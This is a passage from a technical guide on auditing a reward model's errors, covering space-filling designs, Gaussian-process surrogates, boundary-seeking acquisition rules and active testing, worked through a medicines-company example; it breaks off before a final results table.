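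3. Place each point at (slice − u)/n on that factor, where u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1.

Here is a design with five answers for the medicines company. Length runs from 0 to 500 words, confidence from 0 to 10, and the stated dose from 0% to 100% above the correct one. Setting u to 0.5 throughout keeps the numbers round and puts each answer in the middle of its slices.

| Answer | Slices (length, confidence, dose) | Length in words | Confidence | Excess dose |
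|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 3 | 50 | 7 | 50% |
| B | 2, 1, 5 | 150 | 1 | 90% |
| C | 3, 5, 2 | 250 | 9 | 30% |
| D | 4, 2, 1 | 350 | 3 | 10% |
| E | 5, 3, 4 | 450 | 5 | 70% |

Each of the last three columns contains one value from each fifth of its range. With 20 points, each factor's range is divided into 20 slices of width 0.05, and a band covering 10% of the range always includes at least one whole slice. A 20-point Latin hypercube therefore always has a point in such a band, for any factor, whereas 20 random points miss it with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12%.

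This advantage nearly disappears when a fault occurs only under a combination of several factors. None of the five answers in the table is in the top slice for length, confidence and dose together. Across all possible shuffles, a five-point Latin hypercube includes that combination 4.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for five random points. With 20 points and a fault that occurs only when two factors are both in their top tenths, the Latin hypercube misses the fault 80.5% of the time and random sampling misses it 81.8% of the time.

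Deng and colleagues report McKay's result that a Latin hypercube estimates an average with less variance than random sampling if the function only rises or only falls along each factor. For example, if the audit error rose linearly from 0 to 1 with length, the standard error of the average from 20 points would be 0.065 with random sampling and 0.003 with a Latin hypercube. The gain is much smaller for an error that appears only when three factors coincide.

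A shuffle can also line the points up along a diagonal by chance. *Space-filling Design* drew ten-point designs in two factors until one came out roughly diagonal, which took about 4.5 million attempts. That pattern is rare, but there are many other bad ones, and with many factors and few points almost every design has some pattern in it.

Orthogonal arrays are a more reliable remedy than luck. In the 81-run array from the medicines example, any three factors show all 27 combinations of their levels three times each. An auditor can split each of the three levels of a numerical factor into 27 finer slices and assign them at random, one to each of the 27 runs at that level. Every numerical factor then has 81 different values, and every combination of thirds for any three of these factors still contains three points. If a fault occurs throughout the region where length, confidence and dose are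 all in their top thirds, this design will always sample it, whereas 81 random points would miss it 4.7% of the time.

### Maximin and minimax distance designs

Two other designs optimize distances between points directly. *Design of computer experiments* (Pronzato and Müller, 2011) explains them by comparing design points to tables in a restaurant. A maximin design makes the smallest distance between any two tables as large as possible, so that diners can't overhear each other. A minimax design makes the fill distance as small as possible, so that a waiter standing anywhere in the room is close to a table.

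Minimax is what an auditor would want for finding failure regions, but it is much harder to compute. The separation between n points requires only their n(n − 1)/2 distances, while the fill distance requires a search of the whole space for the worst-covered spot. *Space-filling Design* gives a basic algorithm for maximin:

1. Start from a random design and find its smallest distance.
2. Replace one point, chosen at random, with a new random point.
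3. Keep the replacement if the smallest distance has grown, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat thousands of times.

A maximin design also has a fairly small fill distance. At a true optimum, the fill distance is no larger than the smallest separation between design points, because if some spot were farther than that from every design point, moving one of the two closest points there would improve the design. For minimax designs, programs usually replace the continuous space with a large finite set of points, and *Minimax and minimax projection designs using clustering* (2016) builds the design by clustering.

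Maximin designs keep points far apart, which pushes them to the edges of the space. *Exploratory Designs* notes that with many inputs, designs of moderate size often sit in the corners of the cube, so that each input takes only two values. In ten dimensions the centre of the cube is 1.58 from every corner, so a corner design leaves a very large hole in the middle. Such a design would suit the medicines fault, which lies where length, confidence and dose error are all high, but would miss a fault peculiar to answers of medium length. A common compromise is to search for the maximin design among Latin hypercubes, which force each factor to take n different values.

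### Low-discrepancy sequences

A Latin hypercube has a fixed size, so an auditor who can afford 50 more labels can't simply add 50 points and still have a Latin hypercube. Points from a low-discrepancy sequence, such as a Sobol, Halton or Faure sequence, are spread fairly evenly wherever the auditor stops.

Discrepancy measures how unevenly the design points fill the unit cube. The star discrepancy is the largest difference, over all boxes with one corner at the origin, between the share of points inside the box and the box's volume. If half the points fall in one of these boxes and it occupies 30% of the cube, the star discrepancy is at least 0.2.

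Sobol's construction gives each factor its own fixed list of binary fractions, called direction numbers. Each coordinate of point k is the sum of that factor's direction numbers that correspond to the 1s in k's binary form, added digit by digit without carrying. With two factors, the lists can begin 0.10, 0.01 and 0.10, 0.11. Point 3 is 11 in binary, so it uses both entries. The first factor is 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11, or 3/4, and the second is 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.01, or 1/4. Points 0 to 3 are then (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4), which puts one point in each quarter of the square. Later points fill smaller and smaller squares in the same way.

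Low-discrepancy sequences were made for computing averages. The Koksma–Hlawka inequality bounds the error of an average by the star discrepancy times a measure of how much the function varies. According to Deng and colleagues, the discrepancy of a low-discrepancy sequence shrinks in proportion to (log n)ᵈ/n. With 200 points, this expression is 0.14 for two factors and about 87,000 for ten. Since a discrepancy can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative for ten factors. The points may still be reasonably even in practice, but Pronzato and Müller warn that they sometimes line up when viewed along a few of the factors. Deng and colleagues show a ten-point Faure sequence with this defect.

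### Many factors, few of which matter

Covering the unit cube quickly becomes impractical as factors are added. A centred grid with m points per axis in d dimensions has a fill distance of √d/(2m). Keeping this at or below 0.1 takes 8 points per axis in two dimensions, or 64 points in total, and 16 per axis in ten dimensions, or about 1.1 trillion in total.

No arrangement of 200 points can cover a ten-dimensional cube closely. *Quasi-uniform designs with optimal and near-optimal uniformity constant* (Pronzato and Zhigljavsky, 2021) gives a lower limit on the fill distance from volume alone. If every input in the unit cube is within h of a design point, then n balls of radius h cover the cube, so their total volume is at least 1. A ball of radius 0.1 in ten dimensions has a volume of 2.55 × 10⁻¹⁰, so any design with that fill distance needs at least 3.9 billion points. With 200 points, the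 fill distance is at least 0.54, so some input is more than half the cube's width away from every point the auditor checks.

The solution is to assume what statisticians call effect sparsity: each fault depends on only a few of the factors, though nobody knows in advance which. A fault that depends on two of nine factors is a disc in the plane of those two and extends across the full range of the other seven. The design's points then have to cover only that plane when projected onto it.

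A 64-run orthogonal array can accommodate nine factors at eight levels each, with every pair of factors taking each of its 64 level combinations exactly once. If each level is placed at the centre of its eighth of the range, the design projects onto a complete 8 × 8 grid for all 36 pairs of factors, and every disc of radius 0.1 in any of these projections contains a point. A 125-run array can accommodate up to six factors at five levels, with every combination of levels appearing exactly once for any three factors. It therefore always detects a fault that occurs whenever three particular factors are all in the top fifth of their ranges, which 125 random points miss 37% of the time.

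Arrays exist only for certain numbers of runs and levels. Joseph, Gul and Ba (2015), in *Maximum projection designs for computer experiments*, instead define a criterion that works for any number. A maximum projection design, or MaxPro design, minimizes the average over all pairs of points i and j of

1 / [(xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁)² × (xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂)² × … × (xᵢd − xⱼd)²].

An ordinary distance adds the squared differences, so a large difference in one factor can make up for a tiny one in another. MaxPro multiplies them instead, which prevents this. Two points that differ by 0.5 in each of two factors are 0.71 apart, and two that differ by 0.01 and 0.70 are 0.70 apart, so a maximin search treats the two pairs almost equally. Their MaxPro terms are 16 and about 20,400, because the second pair nearly coincides when only the first factor matters. *Robust designs for Gaussian process emulation of computer experiments*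 (2025) shows that the MaxPro criterion follows from maximin under a prior belief that only some of the factors are active.

Joseph and colleagues find such a design by starting with a Latin hypercube and repeatedly swapping the values of two points on one factor. They occasionally accept a swap that makes the design worse so that the search doesn't get stuck. They then adjust the points on a continuous scale. In a comparison of designs with 100 points and ten factors, they judged each design by its worst projection. The maximin Latin hypercube had better separation than MaxPro with all ten factors included, but MaxPro had better separation once they dropped one factor. No design was clearly better on a measure related to fill distance.

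Those comparisons are of geometry, whereas Deng and colleagues compared predictions by fitting surrogates to five test formulas with between 3 and 9 inputs. On the four formulas they ran with 50 to 300 points, no design was consistently the best, and they conclude that the optimized designs perform comparably for prediction. None of the formulas was a reward model, and they scored overall prediction accuracy, which is a poor guide to how often a design places points in a small failure region. The slowest method took 28 minutes to generate 100 designs of 200 points in nine factors and keep the best. A pharmacist needs about that long for two answers, so the differences in computing time hardly matter for an audit.

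Good projections help only if the factors are meaningful. The 4,096 coordinates of an embedding are mostly arbitrary directions, and a fault that depends on one property of the text will usually involve many of them. A Latin hypercube over those coordinates would therefore balance the sample on quantities that are irrelevant to the audit.

### Farthest-point selection from a pool of texts

When the points have to come from a pool of existing texts, as with embeddings, greedy farthest-point selection is the standard choice. It uses only the distances between texts and has four steps:

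1. Pick any text to start.
2. For every other text in the pool, record the distance to its nearest picked text.
3. Pick the text for which this distance is largest, and update the records.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The coffee-house algorithm picks each new answer to be as far as possible from those already picked. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky mention that the name comes from customers in a large coffee shop, who tend to sit as far as possible from occupied tables. Picking 200 answers from a pool of 100,000 requires about 20 million distances, which a computer can calculate quickly.

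The algorithm's fill distance over the pool is at most twice the smallest that any choice of n texts could achieve. To prove this, let h be the fill distance after n picks, and let z be a text at distance h from its nearest pick. The largest recorded distance never grows as the algorithm proceeds, so every pick after the first was at least h from all earlier ones. The n picks and z are therefore n + 1 texts that all lie at least h apart. Let h* be the fill distance of the best possible design. Every text in the pool is within h* of one of that design's n texts, so two of the n + 1 texts must be within h* of the same one. By the triangle inequality, those two are at most 2h* apart, so h ≤ 2h*.

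The last recorded distance is the fill distance h, so the auditor learns the quality of the design without extra computation. If h is 0.6 after 200 picks, no list of 200 texts from that pool has a fill distance below 0.3.

The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the straight-line distance between embeddings scaled to length 1, which equals √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity). Using 1 − cosine similarity instead breaks the inequality but produces the same picks, because the two measures rise and fall together. However, the factor of two becomes a factor of four if the auditor reports 1 − cosine similarity.

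Farthest-point selection finds small, isolated groups that random sampling would usually miss. Suppose 10 of the company's 10,000 logged answers are bizarre in the same way. A random sample of 200 would miss all ten 82% of the time. Farthest-point selection leaves every answer within h of a pick, so if those ten are farther than h from every other answer, it must have picked at least one of them.

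The algorithm also picks other isolated texts. In a real log these probably include truncated answers, broken formatting and text in unexpected languages, so the pharmacists spend some of their time on texts of little interest. With numerical factors, the algorithm similarly tends to place points on the boundary, and *Incremental space-filling design based on coverings and spacings* (2021) notes that this makes a small fill distance harder to achieve. A more serious problem is that the algorithm tends to skip an answer with a wrong dose once it has picked a similar answer with the right dose.

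### A guarantee from smoothness

Covering the space proves something about unchecked inputs only if the audit error can't change too fast. Suppose g changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. Let M be the largest error among the checked inputs. Any input x has a checked input xᵢ within the fill distance h, and therefore

g(x) ≤ g(xᵢ) + L‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ M + Lh.

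So the error anywhere in the square is at most the largest observed error plus L times the fill distance, h. For the 8 × 8 grid, h is 0.088. If the largest observed error is 1.2 and L is 10, the bound is 2.1. With a threshold of 3, this would prove that the misspecified region is empty. If L is 25, the bound is 3.4, which is too high to rule out a misspecified region. With noisy labels, M also needs a margin for the noise. Stronger theorems of this type exist for smoother functions, and Deng and colleagues use them to explain why fill distance matters for surrogates.

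The auditor doesn't know L and can get only a lower bound on it from the labels. For example, if two checked inputs are 0.2 apart and their errors differ by 4, L is at least 20. It could be larger, because the error may change faster between two inputs that nobody checked.

L is likely to be large for text. The audit error compares a score with an expert's judgment, so it is smooth only if both are smooth or if they jump together. Expert judgment jumps when one digit of a dose changes, and the score can jump too, as it did in the earlier tests with paraphrases and the word "SUDO". Adding a negation to the sentence about grants left its embedding at a similarity of 0.98 to the original, a straight-line distance of 0.2. If a wrong dose moved an answer equally far and raised the error from 0.5 to 6, L would be at least 27.5. To rule out errors above 3 after observing none above 1, the company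 would then need a checked answer within 0.073 of every possible answer, a similarity of at least 0.997.

Named factors are more promising, because an effect such as a preference for length may well grow gradually. But two answers with the same length, confidence and dose can still have different errors. The guarantee would then apply to the average error at each setting, and estimating that average takes more than one label. In the medicines fault, the error rises by 5.5 somewhere within the range of one factor, so L is at least 5.5. With 200 points in ten factors, the fill distance is at least 0.54, so Lh is at least 2.9, which is almost the entire threshold. In practice, smoothness is a reason to spread the labels out, but it is seldom strong enough to certify that nothing is wrong.

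### The case for random sampling

Random sampling requires no assumption about smoothness, factors or distance. The auditor only has to state a distribution, such as last month's questions, and draw from it. The sample's average error is an unbiased estimate of the average error over that distribution, and the auditor can estimate its precision from the same sample. In the medicines example, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.55, so an estimate of the average (0.555) from 200 labels has a standard error of 0.039.

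Optimized designs lose this property. Vořechovský and Mašek (2026), in *Uniform maximum projection designs for computer experiments*, generated 10,000 MaxPro designs for each of several sizes and counted how often each part of the cube received a point. The designs undersampled the corners and never visited some regions, so averages computed from them are biased. Vořechovský and Mašek remove the bias by measuring distance as if opposite faces of the cube were joined, so that 0.05 and 0.95 are 0.1 apart. Joseph and colleagues had found that their points favour the boundaries. The two results probably differ because Vořechovský and Mašek kept the Latin hypercube restriction, which spaces each factor's values evenly and lets only their combinations vary.

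Farthest-point selection distorts averages even more. If 10% of its picks were long, confident, wrong answers, the average error across all its picks would be 1.05, nearly twice the true average for traffic. The auditor can't easily correct for this without knowing how likely the procedure was to pick each kind of text.

Pronzato and Müller counter that for any single purpose, some fixed design beats random sampling at a given size. But to use that design, the auditor has to know the purpose and something about g. Random sampling can even have an advantage as the starting point for adaptive methods, since *Space-filling Design* reports that purely random designs are sometimes better for training a surrogate than evenly spread ones.

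An auditor can also use partial knowledge and still get unbiased averages by sampling some groups more heavily at known rates. Suppose long, confident answers make up 5% of the company's traffic and include all the faulty answers. A program can sort the log by length and tone without any labels. The company then draws 100 answers at random from this group and 100 from the rest. On average, this sample will contain 20 faulty answers, compared with two in a plain random sample of 200. The estimated average is 0.05 times the average in the first group plus 0.95 times the average in the second. Its standard error is 0.011, compared with 0.039 for the plain random sample.

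If the company has guessed wrong and the faults are spread evenly over all the traffic, it still finds about two of them. The estimate remains unbiased, with a standard error of 0.052.

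## Surrogate models and adaptive sampling to map the error

If the pharmacists find a long, confident answer with an error of 6, similar answers probably have large errors too, and the company would want to know how far the problem extends. To map it, an adaptive design uses a surrogate, which is a fast statistical model that predicts the audit error at unchecked inputs. The auditor refits the surrogate after each label and uses its predictions to pick the next input. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, because it gives an uncertainty with every prediction.

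### How a Gaussian process predicts the error

A Gaussian process treats the errors at all inputs as jointly normal random quantities. Before any labels, every input has the same expected error m and the same variance τ². A formula called the kernel determines how strongly the errors at two inputs are related. Zhang, Cole and Gramacy (2018), in *Distance-distributed design for Gaussian process surrogates*, use the Gaussian kernel,

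k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−‖x − x′‖²/θ),

where θ is the length-scale. At a distance of √θ the correlation between two errors is 0.37, and at twice that distance it is 0.02.

Suppose the auditor has checked n inputs and recorded their errors in a list y. Let K be the n × n table of kernel values between the checked inputs, k(x) the list of kernel values between a new input x and each checked one, and s² the variance of the rating noise. The standard rules for normal distributions then give a predicted error and a variance at x:

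μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹(y − m)

σ²(x) = τ² − k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(x)

The prediction starts at m and adds a weighted sum of the differences y − m, with more weight on nearby inputs. The variance starts at τ² and falls near labeled inputs. With 200 labels, computing both takes a fraction of a second.

With one label y₁, and r for the correlation between x and the checked input, the formulas reduce to

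μ(x) = m + τ²r/(τ² + s²) × (y₁ − m) and σ²(x) = τ² − τ⁴r²/(τ² + s²).

Suppose the company looks only at confident answers with a wrong dose and rescales their lengths to run from 0 to 1. It sets m = 1, τ = 2, s = 1 and √θ = 0.3. The first answer it checks has length 0.80 and an error of 6.

| Length | Correlation with the checked answer | Predicted error μ | Standard deviation σ |
|---|---|---|---|
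| 0.80 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.89 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 1.79 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.07 | 2.00 |
| 0.00 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The prediction at the checked answer is 5 instead of 6 because part of the surprise may be rating noise. If the company had set √θ to 1, this one label would have raised the predicted error at length 0 to 3.1, above the threshold of 3.

Auditors rarely know the right length-scale, so they usually estimate it by choosing the settings that make the recorded errors most probable. Deng and colleagues describe kernels with a separate length-scale for each factor, so auditors can use the estimates to identify the few factors that matter. For example, if the estimate for formatting is very long, the error hardly changes with formatting, and the surrogate can combine answers with different formatting.

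### What to model, and with what labels

The surrogate should model the audit error rather than the reward score, which takes little compute to obtain directly. *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (2026) warns that a Gaussian process fitted to a cheap judge's scores "can estimate the wrong objective precisely". The error may also be harder to model than the score. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a fairness audit, a small language model needed around 500 queries to imitate a hate-speech classifier's scores, and reproducing the fairness measure under audit took substantially more.

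Absolute errors are awkward to model when the labels are noisy. If the pharmacists' marks have a noise of one point, even an answer that the reward model scores perfectly has an average absolute error of 0.8. The company can avoid this by fitting the surrogate to the signed difference (the score minus the mark) and looking for predictions above 3 or below −3.

Some labels are only yes or no, for instance when experts say whether the reward model ranked a pair correctly. The simplest approach is to code them as 1 and 0 and fit an ordinary Gaussian process. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does this, but the predictions can fall below 0 or above 1. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) replace 0 and 1 with ε and 1 − ε and convert these to log-odds, which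 are −4.6 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01. They fit the Gaussian process to the log-odds and convert its predictions back into probabilities. Yes/no labels also discard information, since errors of 3.1 and 9 can get the same label, so auditors should usually collect graded marks when they can.

The noise term helps decide whether to rate 200 answers once or 100 answers twice. In the example, the first label lowers the variance at that answer from 4 to 0.8. A second label on the same answer would lower it by only another 0.36, to 0.44, while a first label on an unrelated answer would lower the variance there by 3.2. Rating most answers once is therefore better for mapping. The company still needs some double ratings to estimate s² as half the average squared difference between two ratings of the same answer.

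This calculation assumes equal noise everywhere. Pharmacists may agree about doses but disagree about tone, and then some answers need more ratings than others. *Computer Experimental Design for Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2020), a dissertation, develops a sequential design for a simulator whose noise varies with the inputs. Its selection rule is designed to favour repeated runs.

### A guarantee from the fill distance

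The bound in the previous section relied on a maximum rate of change, L. Deng and colleagues give a stronger one for Gaussian process predictions, from a 2004 book by Wendland. Written for the audit error, it is

largest |g(x) − μ(x)| over all x ≤ C × hᵃ × ‖g‖.

Here h is the fill distance, the exponent a is larger for smoother kernels, ‖g‖ measures the roughness of g as defined by the kernel, and C doesn't depend on which inputs the auditor checked. If a is 2, halving the fill distance divides the bound by four.

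The theorem has several assumptions:

- The labels have no noise, so the surrogate passes exactly through them.
- The input space is bounded and has no infinitely sharp spikes.
- The fill distance is already below some limit.
- The function g is smooth enough for ‖g‖ to be finite.

The first and last are doubtful in an audit. Ratings are noisy, and if the error jumps, as it can when a dose changes, ‖g‖ is infinite for the usual smooth kernels. The auditor also doesn't know ‖g‖ any better than L. With many factors, the bound shrinks slowly as points are added. In ten dimensions, halving the fill distance takes roughly 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many points, so the company would need about 200,000 labels instead of 200 to divide the bound by four.

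Like the earlier bound, the theorem is mainly a reason to spread points out. In a later result from the same review, the bound depends only on the fill distance if the kernel is no smoother than the true function. If the kernel is too smooth, the bound also grows when some design points are much closer together than the fill distance. This favours a fairly rough kernel when the auditor is unsure how smooth the true function is. Moss and colleagues chose such a kernel, which falls with exp(−distance) instead of exp(−distance²), because it allows more variation between neighbouring points.

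### Learning the length-scale

Both results suggest that an auditor should avoid checking inputs that are close together. But the auditor has to learn the length-scale from the labels, which requires some close pairs. If all the checked inputs are at least 0.5 apart and their errors look unrelated, the length-scale could be anything well below 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by simulation in 2 to 6 dimensions. For each dimension d, they took 30 true length-scales between 0.1 and √d. For each length-scale and type of design, they generated 1,000 designs with 2^(d+1) points (8 in two dimensions, 128 in six). They drew outputs from a Gaussian process with the true length-scale, estimated the length-scale from those outputs, and recorded the squared error.

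In two to five dimensions, purely random designs and Latin hypercubes did about equally well, and both beat maximin designs. Maximin designs have no short distances between points, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this biases the estimate towards long length-scales. In six dimensions, maximin designs beat the other two. They put many points in the corners of the cube, and the corners of a six-dimensional cube have six different distances between them, compared with two for a square. Zhang and colleagues regard this benefit as a coincidence.

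Their remedy is to choose the distances between points directly. They first tried designs in which all distances were equally common, which did better than maximin designs but generally worse than random ones. The best random designs had mostly short to medium distances, with few at either extreme, so the researchers used a Beta distribution as the target, such as Beta(2.5, 4), which peaks at a third of the longest possible distance. The algorithm starts from a random design and tries replacing a single point 100,000 times, keeping each replacement that brings the distances closer to the target. A second version, called lhsbeta, does the same among Latin hypercubes so that the points also cover each factor evenly. Both versions gave better estimates of the length-scale than all the other designs in every dimension.

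The first few points can affect everything that follows. In another test, Zhang and colleagues used a two-input function that is nearly flat except around one spot, much like an audit error with a single fault. They started with 8 points and added 56 more, always where the surrogate was most uncertain. After all 64 points, runs that started from random or Beta-distance designs predicted far better than those that started from maximin designs or ordinary Latin hypercubes. Widely spread starting points had led to a long estimated length-scale, which sent the next points to the edges of the space, where they tended to confirm that estimate.

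In Deng and colleagues' comparison of predictions, lhsbeta had the lowest errors for small designs on a formula for the position of a robot arm, where maximin Latin hypercubes had the highest. On the other four formulas, lhsbeta had the highest errors of the five designs, though they were still reasonably low. Its advantage probably matters most when labels are few and the length-scale is hard to estimate, as is usual at the start of an audit.

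The company could therefore use its first 30 or so labels on a random sample or an lhsbeta design, and deliberately include some close pairs. Controlled edits are a convenient way to create these pairs, for example by lengthening a 300-word answer to 350 words.

### Rules that reduce uncertainty

An acquisition rule is a formula that uses the surrogate to pick the next input. The simplest rule for mapping the error picks the input with the largest variance σ²(x). In the one-factor example, that is the answer of length 0, which is farthest from the one already checked.

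This rule is less adaptive than it looks, because the formula for σ²(x) contains the locations of the checked inputs but not their errors. If the length-scale is fixed, the auditor could work out the whole sequence before the pharmacists start. The variance is largest far from existing points, so the sequence resembles farthest-point selection and produces a space-filling design. The labels can change the sequence only by changing the estimated settings, for instance by showing that language doesn't matter. Otherwise, finding an error of 6 doesn't affect what the pharmacists check next.

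Picking the largest variance also favours the edges of the space, where a label provides information about few other inputs. A better rule picks the input whose label would most reduce the average variance over all inputs. Labelling x reduces the variance at another input x′ by

c(x, x′)²/(σ²(x) + s²),

where c(x, x′) is the covariance that remains between the two errors after the existing labels. The auditor averages this over x′ for each candidate x. In the example, labelling an answer of length 0 would reduce the average variance by 0.60, while labelling one of length 0.3 would reduce it by 1.15, because the second has neighbours on both sides. The auditor can also weight the average by how common each kind of answer is.

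The reduction formula doesn't contain the errors either, so this rule has the same limitation, but it lets the company send the pharmacists answers in batches instead of waiting for each result. Both rules are reasonable for mapping the error everywhere. They waste labels if the company only needs to know where the error exceeds 3, because they use as many labels to separate errors of 0.5 from errors of 1 as to separate 2.5 from 3.5.

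### Rules that look for the boundary

Level-set estimation finds the inputs where a function exceeds a threshold. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) describes the procedure for a finite pool, which suits an audit of logged answers. After each label, the auditor refits the surrogate and sorts every candidate into an upper set (above the threshold), a lower set (below it) or an undetermined set. The auditor can sort them using the interval μ(x) ± 1.96σ(x), which contains the true error 95% of the time if the surrogate is correct. In the example, this interval runs from 3.2 to 6.8 at length 0.80, so that answer belongs in the upper set, while the other three are undetermined.

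The straddle score picks the next input from the same two numbers:

straddle(x) = 1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − t|.

It is positive exactly when the threshold lies inside the interval. The score is high when the prediction is both uncertain and close to the threshold. With t = 3, the four answers score as follows:

- length 0.80: −0.25
- length 0.55: 3.50
- length 0.20: 1.99
- length 0.00: 1.92

The company would therefore next check an answer of length 0.55, where the surrogate predicts the edge of the fault. Under the largest-variance rule, it would have checked one of length 0. The straddle score would also have favoured length 0 if the first label had shown an error of 1, because the surrogate would then have predicted 1 everywhere.

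Another common rule picks the input most likely to be on the wrong side of the threshold. That probability is 50% wherever μ(x) equals t, even if σ(x) is tiny, so this rule can keep picking inputs on a stretch of boundary that the auditor already knows well. The straddle score gives such inputs a low value because it increases with σ(x).

Every boundary-seeking rule has trouble finding faults that the surrogate doesn't yet predict. Suppose the reward model also overrates short answers in Polish. Until the auditor labels a similar answer, the surrogate predicts an ordinary error for them, and the rule may use most of the budget on the edge of the known fault. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* guards against this by picking a random input with a fixed probability and using a form of the straddle score the rest of the time. An auditor who doesn't know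 how many faults there are should do something similar.

### Estimating how often the model fails

The company may want a single number, the share of its traffic where the error exceeds 3. This failure probability depends on p(x), the frequency of each kind of input. A map gives all parts of the boundary equal weight, but the failure probability hardly changes if the uncertain part of the boundary runs through 0.01% of the traffic, and it changes a lot if the map misses a small region of common inputs.

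Moss and colleagues designed Bayesian safety validation mainly to estimate this probability, for aviation systems. Each round picks three inputs with three rules:

1. Exploration picks the input with the largest uncertainty, weighted by p(x).
2. Boundary refinement picks an input where the predicted chance of failure f is near 50%. It maximizes f(1 − f) plus a small bonus for uncertainty, again weighted by p(x).
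3. Failure sampling draws an input at random from the predicted failure region, with common inputs more likely.

The weighting in the first two rules fades over time, so they start with common inputs and later cover the rest. At the end, if the system is deterministic, the method evaluates the surrogate on a fine grid. The estimated failure probability is the sum of p(x) over the grid points where the surrogate predicts failure, divided by the sum of p(x) over all grid points.

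To find out what each rule contributes, they used an artificial problem with two inputs and two separate square failure regions, one less likely than the other. Each version had 90 checks, and the results are averages over five runs.

| Rules used | Checks that found a failure | Relative error of the estimated probability | Space classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4.4% | 4.4% | 98.0% |
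| Boundary refinement | 41.1% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Failure sampling | 70.7% | 21.7% | 96.0% |
| Exploration and boundary | 18.9% | 18.5% | 98.0% |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 31.8% | 10.1% | 97.6% |
| Boundary and failure sampling | 43.6% | 24.8% | 96.5% |
| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% | 97.8% |

Boundary refinement alone found many failures, but its estimate of their probability was nearly useless because, as Moss and colleagues explain, it concentrates on a single failure region without exploration. Exploration alone found few failures but estimated the probability almost as well as the full method. With only five runs, the difference between 4.4% and 3.6% is weak evidence that the other two rules improve the estimate. They more clearly help to find failures, since the full method found nearly seven times as many as exploration alone.

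The method also did better than space-filling designs that used the same surrogate. With 999 checks on another artificial problem, its relative error was 0.7%, compared with 26% for uniform random points, 45% for a Latin hypercube and 51% for a Sobol sequence. In that problem the common inputs lay near one edge, and the space-filling designs ignored p(x). On a problem with three rounded failure regions, the gap was much smaller, with errors of 0.1% for the method and 0.8% for the Sobol sequence. All these problems had only two input variables, so they provide little evidence about an audit with ten factors.

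The realistic test used a neural network that finds runways in camera images. The two inputs were the angle of the landing approach and the distance to the runway, and a simulator produced an image for each combination. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 images. The estimated failure probability was 0.58%, and at that rate 999 random samples of ordinary approaches would have found about six failures. Nobody knows the true probability, and the estimate depends heavily on p(x), the assumed distribution of approaches.

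For a reward model, p(x) changes as the assistant is trained, so a failure probability estimated for last month's traffic may be far too low for the trained assistant. If the company has kept the surrogate, it can recompute the probability from the new frequencies without new labels. But the surrogate must then be accurate for answers that used to be rare, which is a reason to map the boundary even where there is little traffic today.

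An estimate based only on a surrogate omits any failures the surrogate has missed. The auditor can correct for this by drawing a final set of inputs with known probabilities, favouring those where the surrogate predicts failure, and weighting each real label by p(x) divided by the probability of drawing that input. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* does this after mapping the failures. In its tests, the weighted estimate approached the true failure probability faster than an estimate from ordinary random sampling. *Sequential Design for the Efficient Estimation of Offshore Structure Failure Probability* (2025) instead uses a surrogate for the product of the failure probability and p(x).

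### Active testing of language models

Research on language models has developed the same idea as active testing, which usually aims to estimate the average error over a pool of inputs, the first of the three audit goals. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a second language model as the surrogate, gave it a few labelled examples in its prompt and did not update it afterwards. They drew each input with a probability proportional to the surrogate's predicted error, then used weights to correct for the uneven sampling and make the estimated average unbiased. When the pool is much larger than the number of labels, an input with ten times the usual chance of selection gets a weight of about 0.1, and one with a tenth of the usual chance gets about 10.

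On four text-classification datasets, the method reduced the estimation error by 32% on average compared with random sampling. It failed for one large model on film reviews because of wrong reference labels. Of the 45 reviews with the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled. When the researchers removed the suspicious reviews, the method worked again. An adaptive audit of a reward model has the same weakness, because an answer that a pharmacist misjudged looks like a large audit error, so the audit requests more labels near it. The company should get a second opinion on any surprising label before the surrogate uses it.

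*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested adapted versions of this method on models that write out full answers, and none beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. When the surrogate was wrongly confident about a question, the method rarely picked that question, but when it did, the question's large weight dominated the estimate.

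Liu and colleagues instead divide the pool into groups, as the company did when it sampled long, confident answers more heavily. They have a smaller model answer every question ten times, then sort the questions into five groups by how much those answers differ in meaning. Under statistical theory, each group should get labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its errors. Liu and colleagues estimate that standard deviation from the smaller model's answers and add a constant so that no group gets too few labels. Without the constant, if the medicines company believed that all answers outside the long, confident group had the same error, the formula would assign those answers no labels, and the company would never discover that it was wrong.

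This method matched the precision of random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels, an average saving of 22.9%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 labels instead of 30. The savings are modest, and the questions all had answers that a program could check. But the method is easy to apply and keeps the estimate unbiased.

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is probably the closest published work to a reward-model audit. Four of its nine datasets contain human safety judgments of conversations, comments or images. On those four, general-purpose models acted as the reward models, and each disagreement with the human label counted as a failure. The surrogate was a Gaussian process, and the acquisition rule picked the input that would most reduce the uncertainty of the average.

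Their best kernel treats two inputs as related if other models have tended to fail on both. Because it doesn't use the text, it avoids the problem that embeddings place right and wrong doses close together. The table gives the error in the estimated failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash when 1% of each dataset is labeled.

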